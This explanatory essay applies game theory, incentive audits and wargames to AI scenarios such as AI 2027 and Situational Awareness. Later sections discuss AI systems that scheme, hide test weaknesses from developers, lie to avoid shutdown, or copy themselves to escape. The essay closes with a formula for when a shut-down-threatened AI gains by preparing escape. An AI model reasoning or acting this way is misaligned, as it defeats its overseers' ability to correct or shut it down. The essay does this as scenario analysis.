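# Incentive audits and wargames as tests of whether AI scenarios are strategically stable

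## What it means for a depicted future to be stable

An AI scenario is a written account of the events and choices in a possible future with advanced artificial intelligence. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes a race between the United States and China towards superhuman AI. *AI 2027* (2025) follows an American company and a Chinese rival only months behind it. *AI 2040: Plan A* centers on a deal between the two countries. Each scenario has actors, which are states, firms, factions or AI systems that make their own choices, and an intended outcome, which is the end state or course that the author presents them as settling into. A scenario is strategically stable if the actors really would settle into that outcome because none of them could do better for itself by changing course. Researchers test for stability with written analysis,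 mathematics, computer models, and wargames in which people play the governments and companies.

The tests are needed because one author, or one small team, chooses every actor's moves, so a story can read smoothly even when an actor passes up an obvious gain. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, lists among the common faults of policy proposals that some actor, "for no apparent reason", does not follow its incentives. For example, someone proposing an international agreement on AI safety may forget that the signatories, who would otherwise be racing, are probably looking for ways to break out. The group grants that real actors sometimes act against their own interests because they are ignorant, fail to coordinate or never think of a better option. It asks only that the author give the reason. That reason must come from the actor's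 situation, such as a president's upcoming election, rather than from the needs of the plot.

### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, makes this worry precise. *Game Theory 2* (2019), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, calls a strategy a "complete contingent plan", meaning that it specifies what an actor would do at every point where it might have to choose. Few scenarios include this much detail. A scenario may describe what China did after the United States paused, but not what China would have done if the United States had carried on, which is also part of China's strategy.

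A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one actor, and it covers everything the actor cares about. Payoffs need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes two saints, one devoted to the hungry children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogotá, who face the same prisoner's dilemma as two selfish criminals. Giving the leaders in a scenario nobler motives does not end their conflict unless they come to want the same thing. *Game Theory* also points out that a solution which quietly changes the payoffs no longer addresses the original game. An author who ends an arms race by having both leaders learn to value restraint has changed their payoffs, and should give the reader some evidence that they would change in this way.

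An actor's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A profitable deviation is a change of course that would leave it better off while the others keep to theirs. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each actor, from which nobody has a profitable deviation. The idea in this general form comes from Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, a note of barely two pages. Nash said that one list of strategies "counters" another if each actor's strategy in the first list does as well as possible against the other actors' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a list that counters itself. In modern notation, the starred strategies form an equilibrium if, for every actor i and every strategy s_i open to it,

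`u_i(s_i*, s_-i*) ≥ u_i(s_i, s_-i*)`

Here `u_i` is the payoff to actor i, `s_i*` is its equilibrium strategy, and `s_-i*` denotes the equilibrium strategies of everyone else. The left side is actor i's payoff when it keeps to its equilibrium strategy, and the right side is its payoff when it alone switches to another. The inequality holds when no switch would raise its payoff.

Under this definition, a claim of stability is much easier to refute than to prove. One actor with one better move is enough to refute it, but proving it means ruling out every alternative for every actor, and nobody can list all of those outside a toy game.

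### Two states that can pause or race

Suppose two states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause developing dangerous AI or to race. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

| | State B pauses | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both states pause, State A gets 3, but it would get 5 by racing while B still paused. Mutual pause is not an equilibrium because A has this profitable deviation. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing, so it races again. B faces the same payoffs. When both race, each gets 1 and neither can do better by switching alone. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, though each state would prefer mutual pause.

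This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their size. Each side does best by racing alone, next best if both pause, worse if both race, and worst by pausing alone. A critic who rejects the conclusion has to dispute this order, for instance by arguing that a lone racer would probably lose control of its own AI and so end up worse off than under a shared pause.

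Talking first would not help the two states in this game. Even if A believes B's promise to pause, A does best by racing, and B knows this. Game theorists call such unenforced promises "cheap talk". Letting B move second, after seeing what A did, doesn't change the outcome either. If A has paused, B gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If A has raced, B gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. B races in both cases, and A, foreseeing this, races too.

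Changing the payoffs can make mutual pause an equilibrium. Suppose an outside penalty, such as automatic trade sanctions, takes 3 points from any state that races while the other pauses. The lone racer now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by pausing. But mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, since a state that pauses alone still gets 0 instead of 1. The amended game therefore has two stable outcomes, and the definition doesn't determine which one will occur.

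*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* reports the game theorist Robert Aumann's doubt that players can reach the better outcome simply by agreeing to it. In the amended game, each state wants the other to pause whatever it plans to do itself, because the other's pause raises its payoff from 0 to 3 if it pauses and from 1 to 2 if it races. Even a state that means to race would therefore promise to pause, so the promise carries no information about what it will do. A scenario in which a summit and a handshake move the world from racing to pausing doesn't explain why either state would believe the other's promise, even if the pause would hold once both were in it.

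An equilibrium is not a forecast either. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game with this payoff structure a hundred times, and the players did not end up defecting every time. Nash replied that play in a long series does not show what would be rational in a single round. Repetition and the chance to catch a cheat do change the game.

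### Credible and empty threats

When each strategy is a single choice, as in the table, the search for profitable deviations leaves out how other players would react. *A game theoretic approach identifies conditions that foster vaccine-rich to vaccine-poor country donation of surplus vaccines* calls the Nash concept "somewhat restrictive" because one country's change of policy may lead others to change theirs. Writing the moves in order allows the analysis to include both these reactions and threats.

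Suppose State B has paused and announces that it will bomb State A's data centres if A races. If A pauses, both get 3. If A races and B does nothing, A gets 5 and B gets 0. If B bombs, there is a war and each gets −2. Once A has raced, B must choose between 0 and −2, and it will choose 0. The threat is empty because B would not want to carry it out. A knows this and races. The usual textbook example involves firms. In *Subgame perfection*, an established company threatens a price war against a newcomer, but the war would hurt both, so the newcomer enters anyway.

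The pair of plans "A pauses, and B bombs if A races" satisfies Nash's definition. Given B's plan, racing would lower A's payoff from 3 to −2, and B loses nothing by having a plan it never has to carry out. Game theorists therefore use a stricter standard for games with an order of moves, called subgame perfect equilibrium. It requires each actor's plan to be a best response from every point onwards, including points that play never reaches. B's plan fails this standard because bombing is not B's best response once A has raced.

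B's threat becomes credible if B regards losing the race as worse than war, valuing it at −5 instead of 0. B would then bomb rather than lose, so A does better to pause. The outcome therefore depends on how bad B thinks losing is. A scenario whose treaty rests on deterrence needs to specify this, because the plot will rarely show it. If deterrence works in the story, nobody carries out the threat.

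### Plausible, consistent and stable

Readers easily mistake a scenario's plausibility or internal consistency for stability. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, 2013) defines a scenario as plausible enough when there is sufficient evidence to consider it "occurrable", which it distinguishes from being probable, consistent or desirable. A scenario is internally consistent when its parts do not contradict one another. Even widely used scenarios may not be. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) examined the four main storylines behind a well-known set of emissions scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Using cross-impact balance, a method that scores how well a storyline's assumptions fit together, it found that the four "vary widely in internal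 consistency".

A scenario can have any one of these properties and lack the others. A story in which two rivals sign a pause after a frightening accident is plausible, because rivals have signed arms treaties before, and its plot may be consistent. But with the payoffs in the table, both would still race, so the pause is not stable. In another story, both states race from the start and every choice is a best response, but new chip factories go up in a week, which no engineer would believe. If that story also gives China two different stocks of chips in the same month, it is inconsistent as well, though each state may still be making its best choice in the circumstances described.

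The AI Futures Project found an inconsistency in its own scenario. It wanted the story to have the United States and China agree on a pause before either had an AI that outperformed the best human programmers. It then realised that a robust agreement would be far harder without verification technology, much of which did not yet exist, so it put a crash programme for verification earlier in the story.

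### Stable end states and stable paths

A claim of stability can be about a scenario's end state or the path to it. An end state is stable if no actor would leave it once there. A path is stable if each step is a best response when the actor takes it. In the game with sanctions, mutual pause is a stable end state, but a path to it from a race may not be stable. Two states that are already racing get 1 each, and the first to stop alone drops to 0. A scenario that opens with a race and closes with a pause therefore needs an explanation of who stops first, or how both stop at once.

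The opposite failure, in which every step makes sense but the end state is unstable, is harder to spot. For example, a state might sign a pause because it is losing the race and signing is its best response. It then quietly catches up during the pause, so its reason for signing is gone. The treaty still holds at the end of the scenario, but only because the scenario ends before the state acts on its changed incentives.

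Some outcomes cannot be reached if every player chooses their best response at each move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an abstract game in which the players finish with payoffs of 0 and 5, although another outcome would give them 4 and 5. To reach that outcome, the second player would have to let the first make the final move. The first player would then take 5 instead of 4 and leave the second with −1, so the second does not let her make that move. The entry advises players who want the better outcome to redesign their institutions so that they are playing a different game. The author of a scenario would therefore have to introduce the new institution in an earlier chapter and show that the actors had reason to build it.

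### How researchers test a scenario

In an incentive audit, a reader goes through a scenario on paper, one actor at a time, and checks whether each choice is a best response or, as the AI Futures Project often puts it, whether the world is in equilibrium. In a formal game, an analyst writes down the actors, their options and their payoffs, and computes which outcomes are stable. In human play, people play the actors and pursue their goals against one another. In a simulation, a computer runs many decision-makers that follow stated rules, or language models play the actors instead of people.

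Human play is the most complex method. NATO's wargaming handbook defines a wargame by three elements: players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. The most common form in work on AI is the tabletop exercise, a discussion-based game in which people play assigned actors and a facilitator decides what follows from their moves. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe one they had developed over two years and some 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants. They justify it by arguing that an expert working alone finds it too hard to think past a linear view of events when many actors with many options affect one another.

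In the looser version of the game, players choose their own roles, such as a president, a company executive or a campaigner. A more structured version has eight fixed roles: the president and the defence chief of the United States and of China, and the chief executive and head of AI research at Alphabet and at Tencent. The organisers tell players to try to bring about a world that suits their role's goals, within realistic limits. This instruction makes the exercise a test of incentives. The AI Futures Project, which runs its own exercise, says that play yields scenarios "roughly in equilibrium" because each participant follows the incentives of a role. That depends on players knowing what their actor wants. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about, but far fewer had one for the head of an AI laboratory.

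Play then runs for typically four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In each turn, the players negotiate and then choose public and private actions. Private actions are important for testing stability because they let a player publicly sign an agreement and start a covert project in the same turn. The facilitator works out the results, tells some of them only to the players concerned, and opens the next turn with an update on the state of the world.

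Working out the results is called adjudication. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes several kinds. In free adjudication, the facilitator decides by judgement; in rigid adjudication, fixed rules or dice decide; semi-rigid adjudication mixes the two; and in minimal or consensual adjudication, the players largely agree among themselves on what happened. Role-play tends strongly towards free and consensual adjudication, according to a passage of the handbook reproduced in the blog post *Defence wargaming handbook* (2017). In Avin and colleagues' looser game, results depended heavily on the facilitator's view of how the world works, with occasional use of a random number generator. Their structured version uses dice for part of the adjudication. Each organisation divides a limited supply of AI talent among its projects, and a project gets one die for each unit of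 talent.

After the last turn, the facilitator reveals whatever was still hidden. The players assess how well their actors met their goals, say which developments surprised them, and record any disagreements with how the facilitator resolved actions. Avin and colleagues call this debrief crucial because it lets the players challenge the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

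## Auditing a scenario actor by actor

An incentive audit needs no players, dice or software, so an author can run one on a draft while the plot is still easy to change.

### The steps

The auditor first lists the actors named in the scenario, then those whose consent, money or silence the plot depends on. Authors often leave out the second group. *AI 2040: Plan A*, for instance, puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario uses the two hosts as "strategically convenient geography" when they are sovereign states. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which matter to the supply of advanced chips, would also bargain for security guarantees and access to technology. A commenter on an AI Futures Project essay suggested questions that help find such actors: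 who is allowed to decide, who can override whom, and whom the author expects to comply without enforcement.

Next, the auditor marks the turning points, where the story would have gone differently if one actor had chosen otherwise. These include decisions not to act, such as when a government watches a company build a dangerous system for a year and does nothing.

At each turning point, the auditor lists what the actor wants, knows and can do. The evidence for what the actor wants should come from past conduct or published strategy, not from the choice being tested. If the auditor infers from China's signature on a treaty that China values safety above power, then signing is a best response by definition, and the audit cannot find a problem with it. When listing what the actor knows, the auditor leaves out anything the scenario has revealed only to the reader.

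Then the auditor writes down the best option that the actor did not take. Waiting, complying only on paper, acting in secret and making side deals are easy to overlook. An agreement can be an equilibrium, because no actor gains by switching alone, and still collapse when two companies leave together. A reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* noticed that the US government never simply takes over the AI companies in the scenario. The reader argued that the public dislikes the companies, that the Defense Production Act and past nationalisations provide the legal authority, and that the candidate with the simplest solution wins an election.

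Finally, the auditor asks what stops the actor from taking that option. Its drawbacks may be too great, or the actor may not know about it, lack the power or fear punishment. If the actor fears punishment, the auditor also has to check the punisher's incentives, since the threat won't deter the actor if the punisher has no reason to carry it out. If the text doesn't give a reason and the setting doesn't make one obvious, the gap is unexplained, and the author must supply a reason, change the choice or rewrite an earlier chapter.

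An audit's result can depend heavily on the goal the auditor assigns to an actor. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of succeeding under the US-China deal in *AI 2040*, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. But at a 10% chance, cheating is still worthwhile if the cheater would gain more than nine times as much by succeeding as it would lose by failing. A reader replied that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would win by signing and cheating whatever happened. China would get that slowdown by signing, however, whether or not it cheated, so this goal gives it a reason to sign but not to run the covert project.

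### Scenario scrutiny

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (October 2025), is the fullest published statement of the practice. They ask anyone with a policy proposal to try writing a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and "is the world in equilibrium?", meaning whether every actor is already making its best response.

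Turner and Kokotajlo expect concrete writing to expose six faults in proposals, including actors who ignore their incentives. Some proposals turn out to be empty. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AI may find, when they try to write the story, that they have no idea what it would look like. Other proposals rest on a bad analogy, such as a plan to retrain workers as governments did in earlier waves of automation, even though AI could do the new jobs too. Others stop too early. Turner and Kokotajlo quote the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do after beating China to human-level AI, with perhaps a year before China caught up. A plan may also contradict itself or miss the main problem.

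Turner and Kokotajlo use legal liability for AI companies as an example of a policy that misses the main problem. In *AI 2027*, the leading company, OpenBrain, is unsure whether its newest system is safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. If OpenBrain continues, it risks losing control of the system, but if it stops, it gives up its lead. Turner and Kokotajlo don't see how liability law would help anyone at any point in this dilemma, though they accept that it might help in a different scenario, such as one about criminals misusing AI.

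They also recommend "what if?" questions, which in practice change one entry in the audit. A question can change what an actor wants (what if the chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator?) or what an actor can do (what if China had time to build its own chip supply chain?).

Fixing a problem in a scenario can move it earlier in the story. The AI Futures Project added a crash programme for verification to make its US-China pause workable, and says this changed its real policy priorities as well as the story. But the programme is a new choice and needs its own audit, to establish why governments that have not yet agreed to a pause would fund the means to police one. Friedman also points out that the project's own assessment rates core work on inspection and monitoring as not started or not on track, while the scenario moves from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three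 years.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a binding international safety agreement exists. These conditions give 512 combinations, and the researchers discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an arms race in a world where AI cannot automate AI research. This method does not test whether each state would choose to play its part. The team at first assumed that its arms race would end in acute conflict, but wrote two endings after feedback on the draft suggested that states might act more cautiously.

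Turner and Kokotajlo admit that scenario scrutiny has drawbacks. A story follows one path and doesn't easily accommodate probabilities, so readers cannot tell which claims the author firmly believes and which are guesses, or which details are essential, and may argue over trivial points. Being concrete can make writers more confident even though they are still confused about whatever they glossed over. They think the biggest risk may be anchoring on one scenario, because people judge events they can easily imagine to be more likely. They suggest footnotes, outside reviewers and many scenarios with different starting points.

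An auditor can often show that an actor would depart from the scenario, but not what would happen next, because nobody has written out what follows from the untaken options. Passing an audit also doesn't prove that a policy is good. Turner and Kokotajlo compare a scenario to the blueprint that a building firm submits with its bid, which a client can reasonably demand but shouldn't treat as enough reason to award the contract.

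### Leaders who act against their interests

Leaders act out of pride, under pressure from factions and by mistake, so an audit that assumes they pursue their interests may mislead. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's essay, one reader wrote that the equilibrium test "goes out the window" with people like Donald Trump, citing tariffs and incoherent export controls. The reader was certain that American policy would shift massively if Xi Jinping mocked Trump's record on AI on national television, even though the two countries' incentives would stay basically the same. The reader would apply rational-actor theory only to nations that have stably followed its predictions.

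A reply from the project's side accepted that the world is not in equilibrium and defended the question as a "sanity check". If a plan works only when some major actor behaves against its incentives, that counts against the plan but doesn't rule it out, since the author may argue that the president probably will behave irrationally in the required way.

This answers the objection when the plot needs someone to act irrationally, but it works less well when the plot depends on everyone acting rationally. Suppose that keeping a treaty is each leader's best response throughout a scenario. The auditor finds no gap because no actor passes up a gain, but a real treaty might still collapse over an insult. The auditor should therefore return to the choices that passed the audit and ask what a proud or misinformed leader would do at each.

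An actor's goals and beliefs can also explain some conduct that seems irrational. A leader who will accept heavy losses to avenge an insult wants status, and one who misjudges a rival's progress has a false belief. The auditor still needs evidence from the leader's past, because without it they could explain any choice by inventing a desire for it.

### Actors that are really coalitions

An audit needs to treat a country's factions separately because they want different things. Friedman complains that *AI 2040* has an alarmed president rapidly reorganise the AI industry and bind the country for a decade, although the United States is "not a unitary executive machine". Private firms own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts decide constitutional claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

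A workable rule is to give a member of an actor its own entry if it wants something different from the rest and can either block the actor's move or make another move alone. For example, the Senate gets its own entry when the president signs a treaty, and the owner and the courts get theirs when the government orders a data centre to close. An adviser who disagrees but can't do either doesn't get a separate entry. Giving every agency its own entry would make the audit too long to finish.

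Coalitions also change over time. A ten-year agreement runs through at least two American presidential elections, so a president who has reason to sign it may be succeeded by one who won by promising to leave it. The auditor has to check the agreement again from the successor's position.

When outsiders cannot see a government's internal debates clearly, the auditor can repeat the audit under several readings of the government's aims. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses four "lenses" to examine whether China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks. It finds a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities, but it does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley. A scenario in which China stakes everything on reaching AGI first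 therefore needs an explanation of what changed. CNAS also expects each state's choices to depend on whether both are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it or both do, so an audit entry written for the start of a race may be wrong by the end.

### AI systems with unknown goals

When the actor is an advanced AI system, even its developers may not know its goals. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, lists six kinds of goal that such a system might have after training. It might follow its developers' written rules, or what the developers intended. It might follow a distorted version of either, such as a reading of "always be honest" loose enough to permit misleading statements. It might pursue the rewards or scores that shaped it in training, or things that tended to go with high scores, such as knowledge and power. Or it might have some other goal. A system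 might also combine goals, either by always weighing them against each other or by pursuing different ones in different circumstances.

The auditor should run the audit once for each candidate goal the AI might have, not just for the most likely one. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that an AI's exact goal is very hard to predict, so any single guess is unlikely to be right.

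Suppose that in a scenario, a company asks its AI to list the weaknesses in the tests the AI must pass. An AI that follows its written rules gives the full list, while one that wants high scores leaves out the weakness it exploits to get them. An AI that wants power might answer honestly for years, then leave out the one weakness that would let it escape control. If the plot works under each of these motives, the author does not need to know which one the AI has. If it works only under the first, the author has assumed an obedient AI and should tell the reader. An auditor willing to assign a probability to each motive can add up the probabilities of those under which the plot works.

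The AI's good behaviour throughout training, which a scenario's author might cite, is weak evidence about its goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motive that would each lead a system to perform as well as possible in training. The system might want the influence that comes with deployment, or something closely tied to it, for its own sake. It might want that influence to achieve something else, which would make it a "schemer". Or it might have a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the behaviour its developers select for. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that all three produce the same behaviour in training, so an auditor cannot tell from that behaviour which one the system has.

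### A worked example

In an invented story, a company is about to train an AI system that could design its own successors. The company refuses to stop, so the government orders a six-month halt and sends inspectors to its main data centre. The company stops training and asks its current AI system to check itself for faults. The system reports that it has learned to deceive its testers. Engineers correct the fault, the government lifts the halt, and the new system turns out safe. Foreign competitors never appear, but the story puts the nearest one two years behind, which explains why nobody worries about losing the lead.

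The audit below covers one choice by each of the three actors and tests the AI system under two candidate goals. Either unexplained gap would undermine the scenario's ending on its own.

| | Government | Company | AI system, if it follows its written rules | AI system, if it wants power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice in the story** | Orders a halt | Stops all training | Reports its fault | Reports its fault |
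| **Wants** | No accident before next year's election | To release the new system soon and keep its licence | To obey its instructions, which include reporting faults | To keep its present goals and gain influence |
| **Knows** | What the company reports and the inspectors see | The inspectors visit only the main data centre | The engineers cannot find the fault without its help | The engineers cannot find the fault without its help |
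| **Can do** | Order a halt, inspect, impose fines | Rent computers abroad through another firm | Report the fault or hide it | Report the fault or hide it |
| **Best untaken option** | Rely on a voluntary halt and avoid a court fight | Carry on training abroad in secret | Hide the fault, which serves its goal worse | Hide the fault |
| **What stops it** | The company has already refused | Nothing in the story | Its own goal | Nothing in the story |
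| **Gap** | Explained | Unexplained | Explained | Unexplained |
| **Repair** | None needed | Let inspectors trace rented computers, and give the government a reason to fund this | None needed | Give the engineers a test that works without the AI's help, or state that the ending depends on an obedient AI |

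## Do the actors follow their interests in AI 2027 and Situational Awareness?

In both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, the United States leads a race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and China is close enough to threaten that lead.

### The two stories

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems do more and more of its research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of these systems, Agent-2, for the rival firm DeepCent. By August OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power, DeepCent has 10%, and DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned (has goals its developers did not intend) and is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

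The story splits here into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 wins the government's trust and secretly makes a deal with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. In 2029 the two countries replace both systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone the next year. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, builds more transparent systems, takes over its American rivals' computing power and regains its lead. Its trustworthy AI, Safer-4, then makes its own deal with DeepCent's AI.

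*Situational Awareness* is more of an argument than a story. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed state. He thinks China could catch up by building more power plants and computing clusters than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break out of one too easily. He wants America and its allies to keep a healthy lead, use part of it for safety, perhaps through a six-month delay, and then enforce rules on everyone else.

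Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, observes in *My response to AI 2027* that most critics of *AI 2027* dispute how fast AI will progress. A critique of *Situational Awareness* in Lawfare, a national security publication, likewise addresses the claim that AI could match human workers by 2027. A technical objection matters to an incentive audit only if it changes what an actor can do or who is ahead. Superintelligence could arrive six years later than a scenario predicts without giving any actor a better move.

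### China's options when it is losing

Aschenbrenner's outcome requires China to lose the race and then accept American rules. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state in that position would act before the race was over. They are criticizing a proposal from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, but the argument applies equally to *Situational Awareness*. China's survival is in danger if the United States loses control of its AI, and China is at the mercy of the United States if it keeps control. Either way, China does better by disabling the project before it is finished.

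China could begin by spying on the American AI project, then have insiders or hackers covertly sabotage the AI's training, then openly attack cooling systems and power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They doubt that the United States could protect its project. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

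This is a profitable deviation, and Aschenbrenner's own premises strengthen the case for it. If an American lead will soon neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China should act while those weapons still deter retaliation. A threat to bomb data centres is credible when a state regards losing the race as worse than war, and Aschenbrenner describes losing that way. The long lead he wants for safety would also give China more time to see that it was losing and respond.

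Sabotage would not necessarily leave China safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recommends considering deterrence as an alternative to racing, but warns that it could escalate into war and would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it for good. If companies hardened their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". But the risk of war doesn't support the outcome Aschenbrenner intends, which doesn't include a war over data centres.

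In *AI 2027*, China tries or considers nearly all of these moves. After China steals Agent-2, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks. Chinese officials debate stealing again or acting against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of American AI chips. They also approach American diplomats about arms control. In the slowdown ending, American sabotage slows DeepCent by 25% and later by 40%, and China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. The talks fail because neither government wants to be seen giving in and neither trusts the technology for checking compliance.

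That explains why there is no treaty, but not why China doesn't attack. China's restraint is hardest to explain in the race ending of AI 2027. In November 2027 China's leader understands that American AI could soon bring down his government, and he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. The American president refuses, and China keeps racing from three months behind. By early 2028 DeepCent's AI has its own understanding with Agent-5 and is urging Beijing to build weapons, which could account for China's restraint from then on. For the months before that, the reader has to supply a reason, such as fear of nuclear war.

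China may also have a better use for its spies. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that China would risk them to steal Agent-2. He thinks China is content to follow closely and copy algorithms. Gatlen, in a post titled *AI-2027 Response*, adds that waiting would leave China better placed to steal Agent-4 or Agent-5. This too is a real deviation, because the same spies would steal a more valuable system. But while China waited, it would fall further behind, and American security might improve.

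### Would Washington and OpenBrain slow down?

The committee has the same evidence in both endings, and the outcome depends on how two of its ten members vote. The *AI 2027* summary calls the evidence against Agent-4 "speculative but frightening" and notes that the people deciding would lose a lot of power by slowing down. In the slowdown ending, public pressure and fear of misalignment outweigh that loss.

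Harms finds the slowdown ending full of "wildly optimistic miracles". He expects that a side that stopped and went back to older models would be overtaken. If both sides paused, he thinks enthusiasts would carry the models to other countries while the American and Chinese governments continued their research in secret. Aschenbrenner's reasoning also predicts the race ending. He writes that the United States would "almost certainly race" if its lead were only two months, which is OpenBrain's lead when the committee votes.

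The committee gains by deviating to racing if it thinks losing to China is the worst possible outcome. If it believes Agent-4 will probably seize control, racing is against its own interests, because the AI would win instead of America. Its choice therefore depends on how strongly the members believe the warning. Harms thinks political leaders would treat misalignment as a management problem and ask for better oversight, as they would with human staff.

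AI 2027 concedes part of this. Its race ending was written first, as the more plausible, and its slowdown ending came from looking for the most likely route from the same branching point to a future in which humans keep control. It doesn't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. Slowing down also loses OpenBrain its lead in the story, and DeepCent has caught up by December 2027. OpenBrain pulls ahead again only because it has obtained its American rivals' computing power. The government had planned for this since August, so the committee could vote to slow down and still expect to win, provided those rivals cooperated.

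### Would rival firms give up their computing power?

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the projects of five trailing companies. They sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders agree because they distrust OpenBrain's record on safety and get places in the merged project. In return, they accept token payments and don't sue.

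Each company could do better by holding out. OpenBrain needs the computing power within weeks, so threatening a long court case would give a company a lot of bargaining power, and each would prefer the other four to sign first. Gatlen thinks that the political influence of Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI would deter a president from favouring one competitor at all. Harms expects employees' loyalty to their own companies to be an obstacle.

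The Defense Production Act limits how much a company can gain by resisting a merger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that the Act lets the government compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. In 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, warned that he could invoke the Act during a contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic. A company that refuses to merge may therefore lose its computing power anyway and get no seat in the project. Bargaining for better terms is a profitable deviation, but refusing altogether may not be. The merger would probably still happen, but later and on terms better for the company, and a long delay would risk OpenBrain falling behind DeepCent, which is level with it.

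Harms and Gatlen also object that *AI 2027* has one dominant American company when the real ones are close together. Gatlen quotes a reply from Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, that once AI automates research, it will improve so quickly that even a small lead in time will become a large gap in ability. Gatlen asks why, in that case, DeepCent stays so close to OpenBrain. DeepCent can stay close in the plot because it has a stolen model and nearly all of China's computing power, while OpenBrain's American rivals have neither.

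This is a dispute about how quickly a lead grows and how easily knowledge leaks between companies, so it doesn't point to a better move for any actor. Events since 2025 favour the critics. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel to *AI 2027*, opens by noting that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at the frontier.

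### Would Agent-4 let itself be shut down?

Agent-4 does not try to escape before the researchers discover its scheming. If it keeps the company's trust, it will get to design Agent-5, which is worth far more to it than escaping. In the slowdown ending, it loses that trust, tries to lie its way out, and is then switched off. Harms argues that a system this capable would have foreseen the danger and copied itself elsewhere, set up hidden programs to act if its owners shut it down, and looked for a government willing to host it.

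Invented numbers show when preparing to escape pays. Let V be the value to Agent-4 of keeping its place at OpenBrain, and E the smaller value of surviving as an escaped copy. Let q be the chance that the committee shuts it down. Let d be the chance that somebody catches it preparing, in which case it gets nothing, and assume that preparations nobody notices always work. If Agent-4 waits, it can expect (1 − q)V. If it prepares, it can expect (1 − d)[(1 − q)V + qE]. Preparing is the better choice when

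`E/V > d(1 − q) / ((1 − d)q)`

Suppose d is 10%. While nobody suspects Agent-4, q might be 2%, and escape would have to be worth more than five times as much as staying to justify preparing for it. Agent-4 should therefore wait, as it does in the story. Once the memo is circulating and the committee is split, q might be 50%, and escape would have to be worth only 11% as much as staying. Agent-4 should then prepare, unless the memo has also made its overseers much more watchful.

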